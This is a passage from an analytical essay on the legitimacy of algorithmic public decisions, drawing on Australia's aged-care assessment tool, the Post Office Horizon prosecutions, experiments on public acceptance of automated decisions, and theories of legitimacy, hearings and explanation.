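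The Aged Care Rules 2025, which are part of the law, set out the first two layers. An official pointed out in an internal email in October 2025 that they do not contain the third layer's regression equations, which combine several facts using weights estimated from data. Someone with only the published Rules therefore could not have worked out every result. The national audit office (ANAO) calls the IAT a "rules-based algorithm" in *Aged care single assessment system*, but this describes the first two layers better than the third.

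### Why assessors lost the override

Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that early guidance had promised assessors a way to override the algorithm. The department withdrew that option for ongoing home support just before the program began. Under a manual issued on 31 October 2025, assessors could still depart from the result to recommend short-term programs, such as end-of-life care, or a place in residential care. But if the algorithm put a woman at level 3 and her assessor thought she needed level 4, the assessor had to accept level 3.

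The department gave a legal reason. An official called an assessment delegate formally decides the level, but the Aged Care Act requires the delegate to follow the criteria and methods in the Rules. In the department's view, section 81-10 of the Rules does not allow an ongoing level different from the algorithm's result. If that view is right, the delegate has no discretion over the level, so following the algorithm isn't fettering in the strict sense. The tool might also pass the Finnish test for automation, since an assessor considers the person's circumstances before the software calculates the level.

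It also gave policy reasons. People with similar needs should get the same funding, wherever they live and whoever assesses them. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *About aged care assessments* acknowledges that assessments under the earlier arrangements were inconsistent. Funds are also limited, and HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that over 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026. An assessor meets the person she is assessing but not the others who are waiting, so she may be more willing to raise a level than to lower one. The department adds that assessors still use clinical judgement when deciding what to enter.

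These are serious reasons, and the bail decisions in Harris County show how much results can depend on who is on duty. But consistency only helps if the algorithm's levels are about right, and the department's evidence for that is thin. The department points to a 2023 trial that collected 22,002 assessments. The consultants Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data but not the models the department built from them. They considered it prudent to run a funding classification for a while before letting it determine anyone's funding. They also said they hadn't examined whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

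Schauer's argument from predictability does little to support the department either. An older woman could not have worked out her level in advance while part of the formula was unpublished. His argument about mistakes might support the department more, but testing it would require comparing the algorithm's mistakes with those of assessors, and no published studies examine how well the assessments predict the care people need. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, told reporters that she felt "fury" that it had been turned into a prescriptive algorithm.

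The department's point about clinical judgement is only partly convincing. An assessor can judge how well a man walks today, but her answers won't help him if the questions don't cover how quickly he is getting worse. This seems to have happened to people with motor neurone disease, which can disable someone within months. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* describes a family's complaint that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite extensive needs.

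In June 2026 the government created a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease. Schauer could cite this as the right way to deal with a bad rule, since the government changed it for everyone in the same position. But the change came only after complaints and did not help people with other fast-moving conditions. An assessor with the power to override could have acted on the first such case she saw.

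### What the review figures show

An older person has 28 days after receiving the decision to ask the department to reconsider a level. Liao reports 989 requests for review after the tool became mandatory in November 2025, compared with 170 in all of the 2024–25 financial year under the earlier system. The department had finalised 606 of the 989 by early June 2026.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
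| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for in the report | 65 |

Reviewers changed 132 (59 per cent) of the 224 decisions that they either affirmed or changed. That is a high proportion, but the people who asked for a review probably had unusually strong grounds. The department counted more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, and if assessors kept up that pace, fewer than 1 per cent led to a request. Many people may also have accepted a wrong level because they didn't know how the algorithm had reached it.

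The figures don't show why reviewers changed these decisions. If the Rules bind reviewers as well as assessors, a reviewer can correct a wrong answer and run the algorithm again, but can't decide that the algorithm's level is wrong for the person. The right to human review in Finland has the same limit. The reviewing official can catch false data and misapplied law, but still has to apply the law as it stands.

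### The inquiries and the escalation pathway

Reports differed about what the Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating in April 2026. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) said he was looking into complaints about the tool but not the tool itself. The charity MND Australia, in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), urged him to examine the algorithm as well. But Ground News' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* quotes his spokesperson describing an investigation into "the use of the Integrated Assessment Tool".

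The report Ombudsman Iain Anderson published on 26 October fits the spokesperson's description. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) explains that he examined how the department ran the tool, the law behind it and how much the public could find out about it. He did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct or establish how often they were wrong. HelloCare therefore drew its distinction too sharply, but MND Australia was right to worry that nobody would check the algorithm's results.

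Anderson found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. He agreed that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the algorithm's results, and recommended changing the law so that delegates could substitute a decision if the result was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. He also found that the trials and consultations cited by the department concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports his view that the department had set up its own legal framework without understanding important parts of it, and might still not understand them.

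The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October. Anderson welcomed this but was not yet sure whether outside experts could use it to reproduce results. If they can't, an older person can't check that the software followed its rules, let alone argue that the rules were wrong for her.

Parliament had been pressing for an override since June, when the opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill to restore one. The health minister announced a three-month review that month, but it did not cover human oversight, as Egan reported in *Human oversight not part of IAT review* (2026). The Senate passed the bill in July, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens Call on Labor to scrap broken aged care assessment tool* (2026). In November a Senate committee was still recommending that the government change the law to let clinicians override the algorithms, according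 to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026).

The government instead offered an escalation pathway, which lets an assessor refer a complex case to the department if the funding level doesn't seem to match the person's needs. Liao explains that assessors can change the system's inputs, but the algorithm still determines the level. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair* reports that Anderson doubted this was enough.

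The pathway helps if an assessor has left something out or misunderstood an answer, but it is less useful if all the answers are correct and the level is still wrong. The assessor may then be tempted to describe a woman as less mobile than she is so that the algorithm assigns her the right level. That would make the record false and leave the department with worse data for improving the algorithm. An assessor who could override the result could record accurate answers and explain why the woman needs more.

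An override would create its own problems, because assessors would disagree with one another and people who argued well might get more than people who didn't. The department could limit this by requiring written reasons, checking a sample of overrides and publishing how often assessors raise and lower levels. Repeated overrides for the same condition would also reveal gaps in the Rules, as the complaints about motor neurone disease eventually did.

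The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and it expects a report from an independent review of both algorithms in the first half of that year. To assess the department's case for consistency, the reviewers could have several experienced assessors judge the same people independently. They could then measure how often the assessors agree with one another and with the algorithm, and check whether people at each level get the care they need.

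## Why people and institutions in fact accept automated decisions

Australia's aged-care assessors accepted the algorithm's funding levels because they had no power to change them, and most older people accepted theirs without asking for a review. Both groups could accept the decisions without being impressed by how exactly the algorithm had followed its rules.

Read as a description, the claim that following the rules is enough means that institutions accept automated decisions because those decisions follow the rules. Counting accepted decisions can't confirm this, since institutions may have other reasons for accepting them. Whether the public accepts them is a separate question, because a household whose application is refused may think the refusal is fair, or may think it is unfair and do nothing.

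### Believing in rules and taking part in a procedure

The German sociologist Max Weber thought that stable authority needs more than force and self-interest. In *Economy and Society* (1922), he wrote that people must also believe it is legitimate. They may believe this because of tradition or because a leader seems extraordinary. In modern states, the belief rests mostly on rules, and Weber called this legal-rational authority. A taxpayer obeys the tax code rather than the inspector personally, and the inspector must obey the code too.

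On Weber's account of legal authority, following rules leads to acceptance only among people who already believe that the rules were properly enacted and that the person giving orders has a right to do so under them. Automation seems to suit this kind of authority. Weber compared a fully developed bureaucracy to a machine and wanted officials to apply rules without anger or favour, which a program does more reliably than a clerk. But a household that thought the council had no power to set an income limit would lack the belief Weber described, however exactly the program applied the limit.

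Weber also recognised that people may submit because they are weak or have no acceptable alternative. A woman who pays a welfare debt because she can't face a dispute with the government may have no view on whether its rules are legitimate, so the agency would be wrong to count her payment as a sign of legitimacy.

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued in *Legitimation durch Verfahren* (*Legitimation through Procedure*, 1969) that going through a procedure can make people ready to accept its result. He defined legitimacy as a general readiness to accept decisions whose content is still unknown, within certain limits. His best example is a trial. Neither side knows who will win, so both have a reason to take part. They adopt the roles of claimant and defendant, follow the court's rules and choose which points to dispute. By the time the judge rules, the loser has helped to reduce a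 broad quarrel to a few questions and has publicly treated the court as the place to settle them. She doesn't have to think the judge was right, but if she goes on protesting, other people tend to see a private grievance and leave her to it.

Weber's explanation does not require the person affected to take part, since a taxpayer can accept an assessment she never discussed with anyone. Luhmann's mostly depends on participation, although he thought procedures also influence people who only watch. In the heating grant scheme, a household types in a number and receives a letter, with no dispute to narrow and no chance to explain late wages. Luhmann was describing a process people go through over time, and a comparison that takes a fraction of a second gives them almost nothing to go through. A hearing after the refusal would fit his theory much better, but the acceptance would then come partly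 from the hearing.

### The Post Office and its computer

Institutions can accept a computer's output even when no one has shown that the computer followed its rules. The British Post Office did this for years with Horizon, its branch accounting system, which Fujitsu supplied. The self-employed subpostmasters who ran most branches regularly counted their cash and compared the total with Horizon's figure. If the count was lower, the Post Office usually told them to pay the difference, and it prosecuted many of them.

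Horizon's figure could be wrong. In 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording an £8,000 cash delivery when the screen seemed to freeze. The subpostmaster pressed enter several more times, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so £24,000 appeared to be missing.

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records. According to the Law Gazette, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended in 1997 that the section be repealed, as the Post Office had wanted. One concern was that prosecutions could fail on technical requirements. After the repeal, courts presumed under common law that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice's call for evidence, *Use of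 evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), describes this in simple terms as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

A defendant could rebut the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence she would need. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who had run a branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers had argued that Horizon might be at fault and had asked for more information about its problems, but the judge let the trial go ahead without it. Misra was pregnant when the judge sent her to prison. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

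According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. The rate rose from about 8 convictions a year to more than 50. (Some accounts give a total of about 700, roughly the number the Post Office itself prosecuted.) The increase doesn't show how much the presumption contributed, because the Post Office installed Horizon across the country at almost the same time as section 69 was repealed. Faulty software would have produced more apparent shortfalls under either rule.

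In 2019 a High Court judge ruled on a claim by 555 subpostmasters against the Post Office. He found that bugs in its Horizon accounting software had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that the original version was "not remotely robust". In May 2024 an act of Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in Horizon cases.

This history partly supports the descriptive claim, because the assurance that Horizon worked strongly influenced investigators and courts. But the assurance was false in many cases. The courts acted on a belief that the system had conformed, and the presumption let them hold that belief without testing it. An institution that accepts outputs this easily may never find out whether its system has procedural validity.

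The Post Office had other reasons to accept Horizon's figures, since it wanted to recover the money and protect the reputation of a system on which all its branches depended. The government attributes the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence about Horizon, and proper disclosure could have helped defendants overcome the presumption. Some subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting, hoping to avoid prison for theft. On the official record, a guilty plea looked like agreement with the computer, even if the person making it had no idea where the money had gone.

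### Reforming the presumption

The presumption is useful in practice because almost every criminal case now includes text messages, till receipts or phone records, and courts could not call an engineer to vouch for each one. The Ministry of Justice therefore asked whether a new rule should treat messages between people differently from records that software generates itself.

Its call for evidence closed on 15 April 2025. The Conservative peer Lord Keen pointed this out almost a year later in a debate on the Victims and Courts Bill (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti had proposed an amendment in February 2026 to bring back section 69, according to Parallel Parliament. The same month, Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reported that the minister Lord Stockwood had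 said work was under way to bring the issue to its "logical conclusion".

On 10 March, Chakrabarti offered a more flexible version of her amendment. It would have abolished the presumption and let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament records that she withdrew the amendment, trusting the government to act through court rules and guidance to prosecutors. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, was willing to try the government's approach but noted that it left the presumption in place.

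Arbuthnot also read out comparisons from a letter the minister had sent him. In France, digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and in Germany, systems must meet formal test protocols before courts can rely on their output. He observed that criminal justice in such countries had not ground to a halt. This is a fair reply to the claim that courts couldn't manage without the presumption, although the letter's summary doesn't show how strictly courts apply those rules.

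Changing the presumption would not help much if defendants still couldn't examine the software. In the same debate, recorded on Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how someone could prove a fault without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. Lord Beamish described cases involving Capture, an earlier Post Office program that branches ran from floppy disks. The first was going to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing it. Trouble with software isn't confined to the Post Office. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* cites revelations that a bug in the courts service's own software had caused evidence to disappear or appear lost.

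### Officials who receive algorithmic advice

Many officials get a recommendation from software and then make the decision themselves. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's advice and overlook signs that it is wrong. The software follows its rules equally well in every case, so if officials accepted its advice simply because it had followed its rules, they should accept it about equally often across cases.

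*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge deciding whether to require cash bail saw risk scores and a recommendation only in randomly chosen cases. The recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. An earlier analysis of the experiment found that they had little overall effect on what the judge decided. That is evidence against blanket deference, although an experiment in one county can't show how judges elsewhere behave.

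Dutch experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. Participants decided on teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance and other information that could contradict it. In studies of 605 and 904 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. But in the second study, they followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority.

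The researchers then repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. They again found no special deference to the algorithm, but this time stereotypes made no clear difference. They ran this study shortly after the childcare-benefits scandal, which they suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, whether officials accept advice depends partly on recent news.

Selective deference can also improve decisions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-protection hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that a technical fault had caused the tool to display some wrong scores. The staff were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could compare the score with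 the report and other records about the family.

Jurors in the Horizon trials had much less to compare with the computer's figures, and the aged-care assessors had plenty of information but no power to overrule the result. The experiments therefore suggest that officials are more likely to question software if they have independent information and permission to act on it, but not that they will generally catch mistakes. In Allegheny County, staff responded differently to right and wrong scores, so they cared about more than whether there was a score.

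### Reasons in a refusal letter

Researchers usually use vignettes, short invented cases that participants read and rate, to study what the public accepts. Henning and Langenbach (2024) came close to testing the descriptive claim directly in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*. They recruited 4,250 people in Germany, matched to the population by age, gender and education. Each participant read about three official decisions, on a refugee's transfer to another town, a daycare place and admission to a master's course.

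Some letters carried an official's signature, and others stated that the decision was fully automated. The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. In the daycare case, one version told the mother only that there was no place for her child. Another added that the authority allocated places under the "applicable regulations", and a third gave general criteria, such as the capacity of the daycare centres. The remaining two added a detail about her own application. One said that she might have got a place if she had considered centres farther away, and the other said that the centres she had chosen were full.

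Participants rated how fair the result was and how fairly the applicant was treated, each from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised this average across all three cases, compared with giving no reason.

| What the letter added | Decision by an official | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| A reference to the applicable regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 |
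| General criteria | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Criteria and what would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Criteria and why this applicant got this result | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Telling people that the authority had followed its regulations made the decision seem fairer, but only by about a third of a point. For automated decisions, explaining the individual result had about four times that effect. Participants rated automated decisions about half a point or more lower than officials' decisions when the letter gave no reason or only a general one, but only about 0.2 points lower when it gave an individual one.

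The pattern differed in the university case when an official made the decision. A bare reference to the regulations then did as well as individual reasons. The general criteria there were unusually long, and Henning and Langenbach suggest the length may have put readers off, but their experiment can't confirm this.

The individual reason given to the mother was also a good one, since a full daycare centre has no places to offer. A specific but bad reason might have made the decision seem less fair than no reason at all. The experiment didn't test a bad reason, so it can't separate the effect of getting an individual explanation from the effect of learning that the refusal was sensible.

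### Outcomes, appeals and human involvement

An earlier study did include bad reasons. In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) ran nine online surveys, each with 384 to 538 American respondents, about companies' decisions on online advertisements, music, videos, job applications and insurance claims. Respondents used a slider from −100 to 100 to show how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate.

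Ratings depended heavily on the outcome. In a survey that varied only the type of decision and its outcome, a bad outcome for the person affected lowered the rating by about 44 points. In another survey, which also varied the safeguards, a bad outcome lowered it by 27 points. Offering an appeal to a review board raised the rating by 8 points compared with only telling people that a computer had decided. An annual independent audit for bias raised it by 3, and an assessment of the system's impact lowered it by almost 5. Having a professional oversee the system made no clear difference.

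The option to appeal raised the average rating from −4 to 18 among people with bad outcomes, but only from 33 to 36 among people with good outcomes. People who get what they want may not care much whether they could have appealed.

The basis of the decision could outweigh these other factors. When respondents learned that a decision had depended partly on the person's race, the average rating for good outcomes fell from 33 to −34. Offering an appeal raised it only to about −25. A program that used race because its rules required it would conform perfectly, but these respondents would still have thought its decisions illegitimate. This is strong evidence that conformity isn't enough to make the public accept a decision, though it doesn't show what companies accept.

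Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (*Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, 2023) studied how much people want humans involved. They asked 1,598 people in the United States about three kinds of public decision: where to send police patrols, which pupils to admit to a school and where to settle refugees. Participants learned how the authority would decide but not what it decided, and rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

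| Who analyses the case | Average fairness |
|---|---|
| A human and an algorithm in every case; the human decides | 5.20 |
| A human alone | 4.89 |
| Usually the algorithm alone; the human sometimes checks and has the final say | 4.84 |
| The algorithm alone, with no possibility of a human override | 4.64 |

All four averages are above the middle of the scale, so participants found even the fully automated procedure fairly acceptable. The differences are small. The largest, between the top and bottom rows, has an effect size of r = 0.155, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The preference for combining people and machines resembles the result of the baseball survey, in which most players and fans wanted umpires to keep making calls.

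Participants rated a procedure in which a human usually relies on the algorithm about as highly as one in which a human does all the work, since the gap between the second and third rows was not statistically significant. This could encourage an agency to keep an official who is nominally in charge but rarely looks at a case.

Participants also estimated each procedure's accuracy. They expected the combination in the top row to be the most accurate, which explained part of its higher fairness rating. But expected accuracy didn't explain their dislike of full automation, because they rated the algorithm alone as less fair than a human alone even though they thought it would be about as accurate. That difference would be hard to explain if people cared only about whether a procedure applied its rules correctly.

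### What invented cases leave out

None of the participants in these experiments lost a daycare place or a job. Martin and Waldman's respondents judged 20 to 30 cases in about ten minutes, or about half a minute or less per case. A parent who has been refused a daycare place may read the letter many times, show it to friends and look for mistakes. She may also care less about its wording than about finding other childcare quickly.

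Henning and Langenbach asked separately about the fairness of the result and of the treatment, but the two ratings were closely correlated (0.88). When people call a procedure fair, they may partly mean that they don't mind the result. This makes it hard to separate belief in rules, as Weber described it, from approval of a sensible decision.

Luhmann's explanation is even harder to test with vignettes, because reading about a procedure takes too little time for anyone to adopt a role in it or commit to a position. A vignette therefore won't show whether people accept a loss more readily after a long hearing. Experimenters also tell participants what the system did, whereas Horizon's users had to work out for themselves whether to believe the computer, and the Post Office told some of them that nobody else was having problems.

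The biggest gap is that the surveys asked members of the public for ratings, while the descriptive claim is about agencies and companies. An agency may accept a result because the software is cheap, because the law requires it, or because admitting a fault would be expensive. To find out how much conformity matters, researchers would have to follow agencies that receive evidence of a fault and see whether they stop accepting the results. The Australian department that ran Robodebt kept accepting results based on income averaging even after it lost individual cases over the method.

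A field experiment could answer some of the questions about the public. An agency could randomly vary the explanation in real refusal letters and count how many people appeal. Fewer appeals might mean that people found the refusal fair, or that the letter made them think an appeal was pointless, so the researchers would also need to interview people who hadn't appealed.

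## Legitimacy, reasons and the chance to contest

Suppose the heating grant scheme is lawful, leaves nothing to discretion and makes no mistakes, but the town hasn't voted for two years. The national government, acting under a valid law, dismissed the councillors and appointed a commissioner, who chose the limit of 1,200 alone. A household with 1,300 could agree that it was correctly and lawfully refused, and still ask why one appointed man decides who gets help with heating.

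Another household might object that it had no chance to comment before the refusal and that nobody answers its letters now. It might not care who chose the limit. Both households doubt the council's right to impose the result, even though the result follows from lawful rules.

### Why public belief is a poor guide

Stone and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation*, argue that writers on automated decisions often confuse normative legitimacy (whether a power really is permissible) with perceived legitimacy (whether people believe it is), or with qualities such as fairness, accuracy and efficiency. A system can be fair, accurate and efficient and still be used by someone who has no right to use it.

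The preprint *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) explains why people can believe an institution is legitimate when it isn't. The public thought well of Volkswagen and Enron until their misconduct came out. Automated systems make such mistakes more likely because people stop questioning institutions they deal with every day, computers seem objective, and companies often keep their software secret.

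Perceived legitimacy still matters because an institution that needs public support has to respond when it loses that support. Campaigners against sweatshops put pressure on Nike and Apple in this way. But someone who calls police facial recognition illegitimate is claiming that the practice is wrong, not that it is unpopular.

### When automation moves power

Stone and Mittelstadt treat power as the ability to make decisions that affect other people's interests without needing their agreement. They assume that an institution that already holds a power legitimately doesn't need a new justification each time it uses that power. This assumption supports the case for automation. If elected councillors set the limit, clerks applied it for years and a program now applies it in the same way, nobody has obviously gained any power. Evidence that the program follows the rule is useful here because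 it shows that the councillors' rule is still the one in force.

Automation often does shift power, though. Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, points out that individuals could once influence bail decisions in many jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. The chief executive of Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, could do so by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. The program would then follow the new definition as exactly as the old one.

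The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has argued that AI creates no new need for justification when governments use it inside systems that were already coercive. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that when a new party gains power over people, or an existing party gains a different power, the new relationship must be justified regardless of the amount of coercion. They count a substantially different way of reaching decisions as such a change, so a council that replaced interviews with a form might need to justify its power again even if the income limit stayed the same.

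### Consent, public reason and democratic authorisation

Political philosophers have proposed several ways to justify the power of the state, and Stone and Mittelstadt test three of them on automated systems.

The simplest basis for legitimacy is consent. Members of a chess club that pairs players by computer can read the pairing rule and leave if they dislike it, so they have little reason to complain when they draw a strong opponent. But a household that needs help with heating has no other council to apply to, and agreeing to a form it doesn't understand is poor evidence of consent. According to Stone and Mittelstadt, automated systems often fail the test of consent because they are involuntary and opaque in these ways.

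Theories of public reason hold that power must rest on reasons that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their religion or way of life. This requirement would rule out a grant scheme that favoured one faith. It would help less in choosing between a limit of 1,200 and 1,300, since reasonable people could accept the arguments for either.

The third way is democratic authorisation, in which the people or their representatives confer the power. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent and public reason can legitimate some automated systems but face serious difficulties, and that democratic authorisation is more promising and applies more widely. They were more pessimistic in the preprint's abstract, where they judged the prevailing philosophical view of legitimacy unsuited to automated systems. They do not treat authorisation as easy or claim that every system deserves it in either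 version, and in the preprint they say that abolishing a system will often be better.

On this view, the commissioner's scheme lacks something that the elected council's scheme has, even if the two programs are identical. Even so, councillors who vote for "an automated grant system" may never see its definition of income. Their vote authorises the scheme, but it is a weak basis for saying that they authorised a contractor's decision to count a lodger's rent as income.

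### Who decides, how, and for what

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) holds that those who govern through algorithms need proper authority, legitimate procedures and justified aims. The same program can meet some of these standards and fail others.

One question is who holds the power. For the heating grant, it might be the councillors, the commissioner or the contractor, and a log of correct comparisons would look the same in each case. Another question is what the power is for. Helping poor households is a good aim, but the program would apply the limit just as correctly if the council had set it to drive certain families out of town.

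Following the rules answers part of the question of how power is used. Stone and Mittelstadt list several conditions for that use: notice and a chance to comment, consistency, transparency, and ways to contest a decision. A program that applies one rule to everybody is consistent, and if the council also publishes the program, that provides some transparency. But the council could do both without telling households about the rule beforehand or listening to them afterwards.

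Good procedures for making decisions don't settle who should make them. Meta created an Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post on its platforms, and the board publishes reasoned opinions much as a court does. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, accepts that such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary, but argues that they don't explain why a company, or a board it set up, should have so much power over public speech. Abiri is writing about perceived legitimacy, so his direct claim is that the public won't be convinced. The moral argument has the same gap, because careful procedures don't establish that whoever adopted them was entitled to do so.

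### Explanations owed to the public

Lazar argues that the powerful owe explanations to the whole political community, not only to the refused household. He defines power as one person's ability to shape another's prospects, options or beliefs when the other can't do the same in return. Such power is in tension with individual liberty, with people's standing as equals, and with a community's ability to govern itself, so it is permissible only if those who hold it follow legitimate procedures and have proper authority.

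Lazar calls the next step the publicity requirement. When somebody governs, which includes setting and enforcing the norms of an institution, reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether they are being governed legitimately. They can't do this unless those in power can explain their decisions, so those in power have a duty to explain.

Whether an explanation is good depends on what its audience needs it for. The household wants to know whether to dispute the refusal, so it needs the income figure the program used and the definition behind it. A local journalist wants to know whether the council may run the scheme at all, so she needs the resolution, the statute, and the name of whoever chose the definition. A proof that the program ran correctly would leave most of their questions unanswered. If the council had sealed the program cryptographically, the journalist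 could confirm that it applied the same rule to everyone, but not that it was entitled to adopt that rule.

Lazar's argument can still allow some secrecy. For example, Parliament could openly decide that the tax authority may hide how it selects people for audit, and let a court inspect the method. The public would then know who had authorised the secrecy and who was checking the method.

The philosopher John Danaher has argued that rule by algorithms is illegitimate because people can't understand it. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity undermines legitimacy only by causing violations of people's rights and of duties owed to them. This correction is useful because a secret program that times a town's traffic lights may violate nobody's rights. The harm from a secret grant program is easier to name, since a household that doesn't know why it was turned down can't say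 what went wrong.

### A hearing and an argument

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011) that legal theorists have neglected this harm. They often describe the rule of law as a list of qualities rules should have, such as being public, clear, general and stable. The heating grant program could score well on all of these. Waldron thinks most people who demand the rule of law also mean that an impartial tribunal should hear someone before the state imposes a penalty or serious loss on her. She should be able to present evidence, challenge the evidence against her, argue about what the law means, and receive reasons that respond to what she said.

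Waldron argues that hearings do more than catch errors. Applying a rule to a person, he says, differs from deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, because the person has her own view of her situation and how the rule bears on it. An official who never asks for that view treats her as a thing to be dealt with, which is wrong even if the official reaches the right result.

Automation most easily removes the chance to argue about what a rule's terms mean. The widow whose lodger pays her 200 in rent might argue that the rent only covers the electricity and repairs his room costs her, so it isn't income in any sense that matters to a heating grant. The council may have considered rent carefully and published its reading, but she can still think that reading is wrong. The online form only accepts a figure, so she can't use it to argue about what the figure should include.

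Waldron admits that this view makes law less predictable, because if people can argue about what a rule means, nobody can be quite certain in advance how it will apply. He sees allowing such argument as part of respecting people under the law, since it treats them as able to reason about the rules as well as obey them. A council that valued predictability above everything would see the uncertainty as a drawback.

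Hearings also take time, and Waldron's list describes something close to a trial. Courts have tried to match the procedure to the stakes. In *Mathews v Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court considered whether the government had to hold an oral hearing before it stopped a man's disability benefits. It weighed how much the person stood to lose, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and how far a better one would reduce it, and what the extra procedure would cost the government. It decided that written submissions beforehand and a hearing afterwards were enough. On that approach, a household refused a small grant might be entitled to a phone call with somebody who can change the decision, while a worker whom Michigan accused of fraud was entitled to much more. Both would be entitled to some chance to contest the decision, even if the program had followed its rules.

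### Reasons that the program can print

Giving reasons may seem easy for a rule-based program. The council could have it print, "Your income last month was 1,300. The limit is 1,200. With an income below 1,200 you would have received the grant." This explanation is specific to the household, and experiments suggest such explanations make refusals seem fairer. It is also more reliable than some human explanations, because a clerk may give a respectable reason that wasn't her real one, whereas the printed comparison is the program's only basis for refusing.

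This kind of explanation is enough for some disputes. If the household earned 1,150, it will spot the mistake. But citing the rule to explain the refusal doesn't justify the rule itself. The council would have to explain separately why it chose 1,200 and why it counts wages in the month when the employer pays them.

The printed letter also comes before the household has said anything, but Waldron wants reasons that respond to a person's argument. The council could connect a language model to the program and have it reply to the widow's point about repairs, and the reply might be clear and polite. If the model cannot change the result, the reply is a defence of a decision already made, and her argument had no chance of succeeding. If the model can change the result, the council is letting it interpret the resolution, and needs to show that the council had the authority to allow this and that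 the model interprets well.

For systems too complex to explain case by case, Abiri suggests that institutions could publish stable principles stating what a system is meant to do and what it will not do, send short letters giving reasons for decisions with serious consequences, and offer a second look that people can predict and use. The principles and letters can come from the rules, but the second look requires someone who is able to disagree with the rules.

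### Could AI make government easier to check?

Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that government was already hard to understand before computers. Modern agencies need experts to deal with complex problems, but expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, legislators and citizens to follow. American law responded by requiring agencies to keep records, give reasons and consult, and the paperwork itself became impossible to follow. For example, a recent revision of the US limit on fine particles in the air took three years to change one number, and involved 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble.

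Caputo thinks AI could reduce the cost of understanding all this. It could put technical material into plain language, point out the assumptions that a conclusion depends on, and let a judge or citizen question a huge record. He proposes three legal changes to go with it:

- A "Model and System Dossier" would record the purpose, versions, testing and monitoring of each AI system that an agency uses in a decision.
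- A "material-model-change trigger" would identify updates that in effect amend the rule a system applies, and require the agency to go through a proper process before making them.
- Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, instead of deferring to their expertise.

Caputo's proposed trigger for public notice addresses a real weakness in judging decisions only by whether they follow the rules. When Colorado's programmers put incorrect rules into the benefits system, the software followed them, and only a comparison with the earlier policy would have shown that the policy had changed. Under Caputo's proposal, a coder would have to tell the public before starting to count rent as income.

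Deferring to audits is riskier. Australian ministers used the Ombudsman's favourable report on Robodebt's calculations to defend a scheme that had no legal basis. An audit of accuracy could be misused in the same way unless the auditor also had to check whether the agency was entitled to apply the rule.

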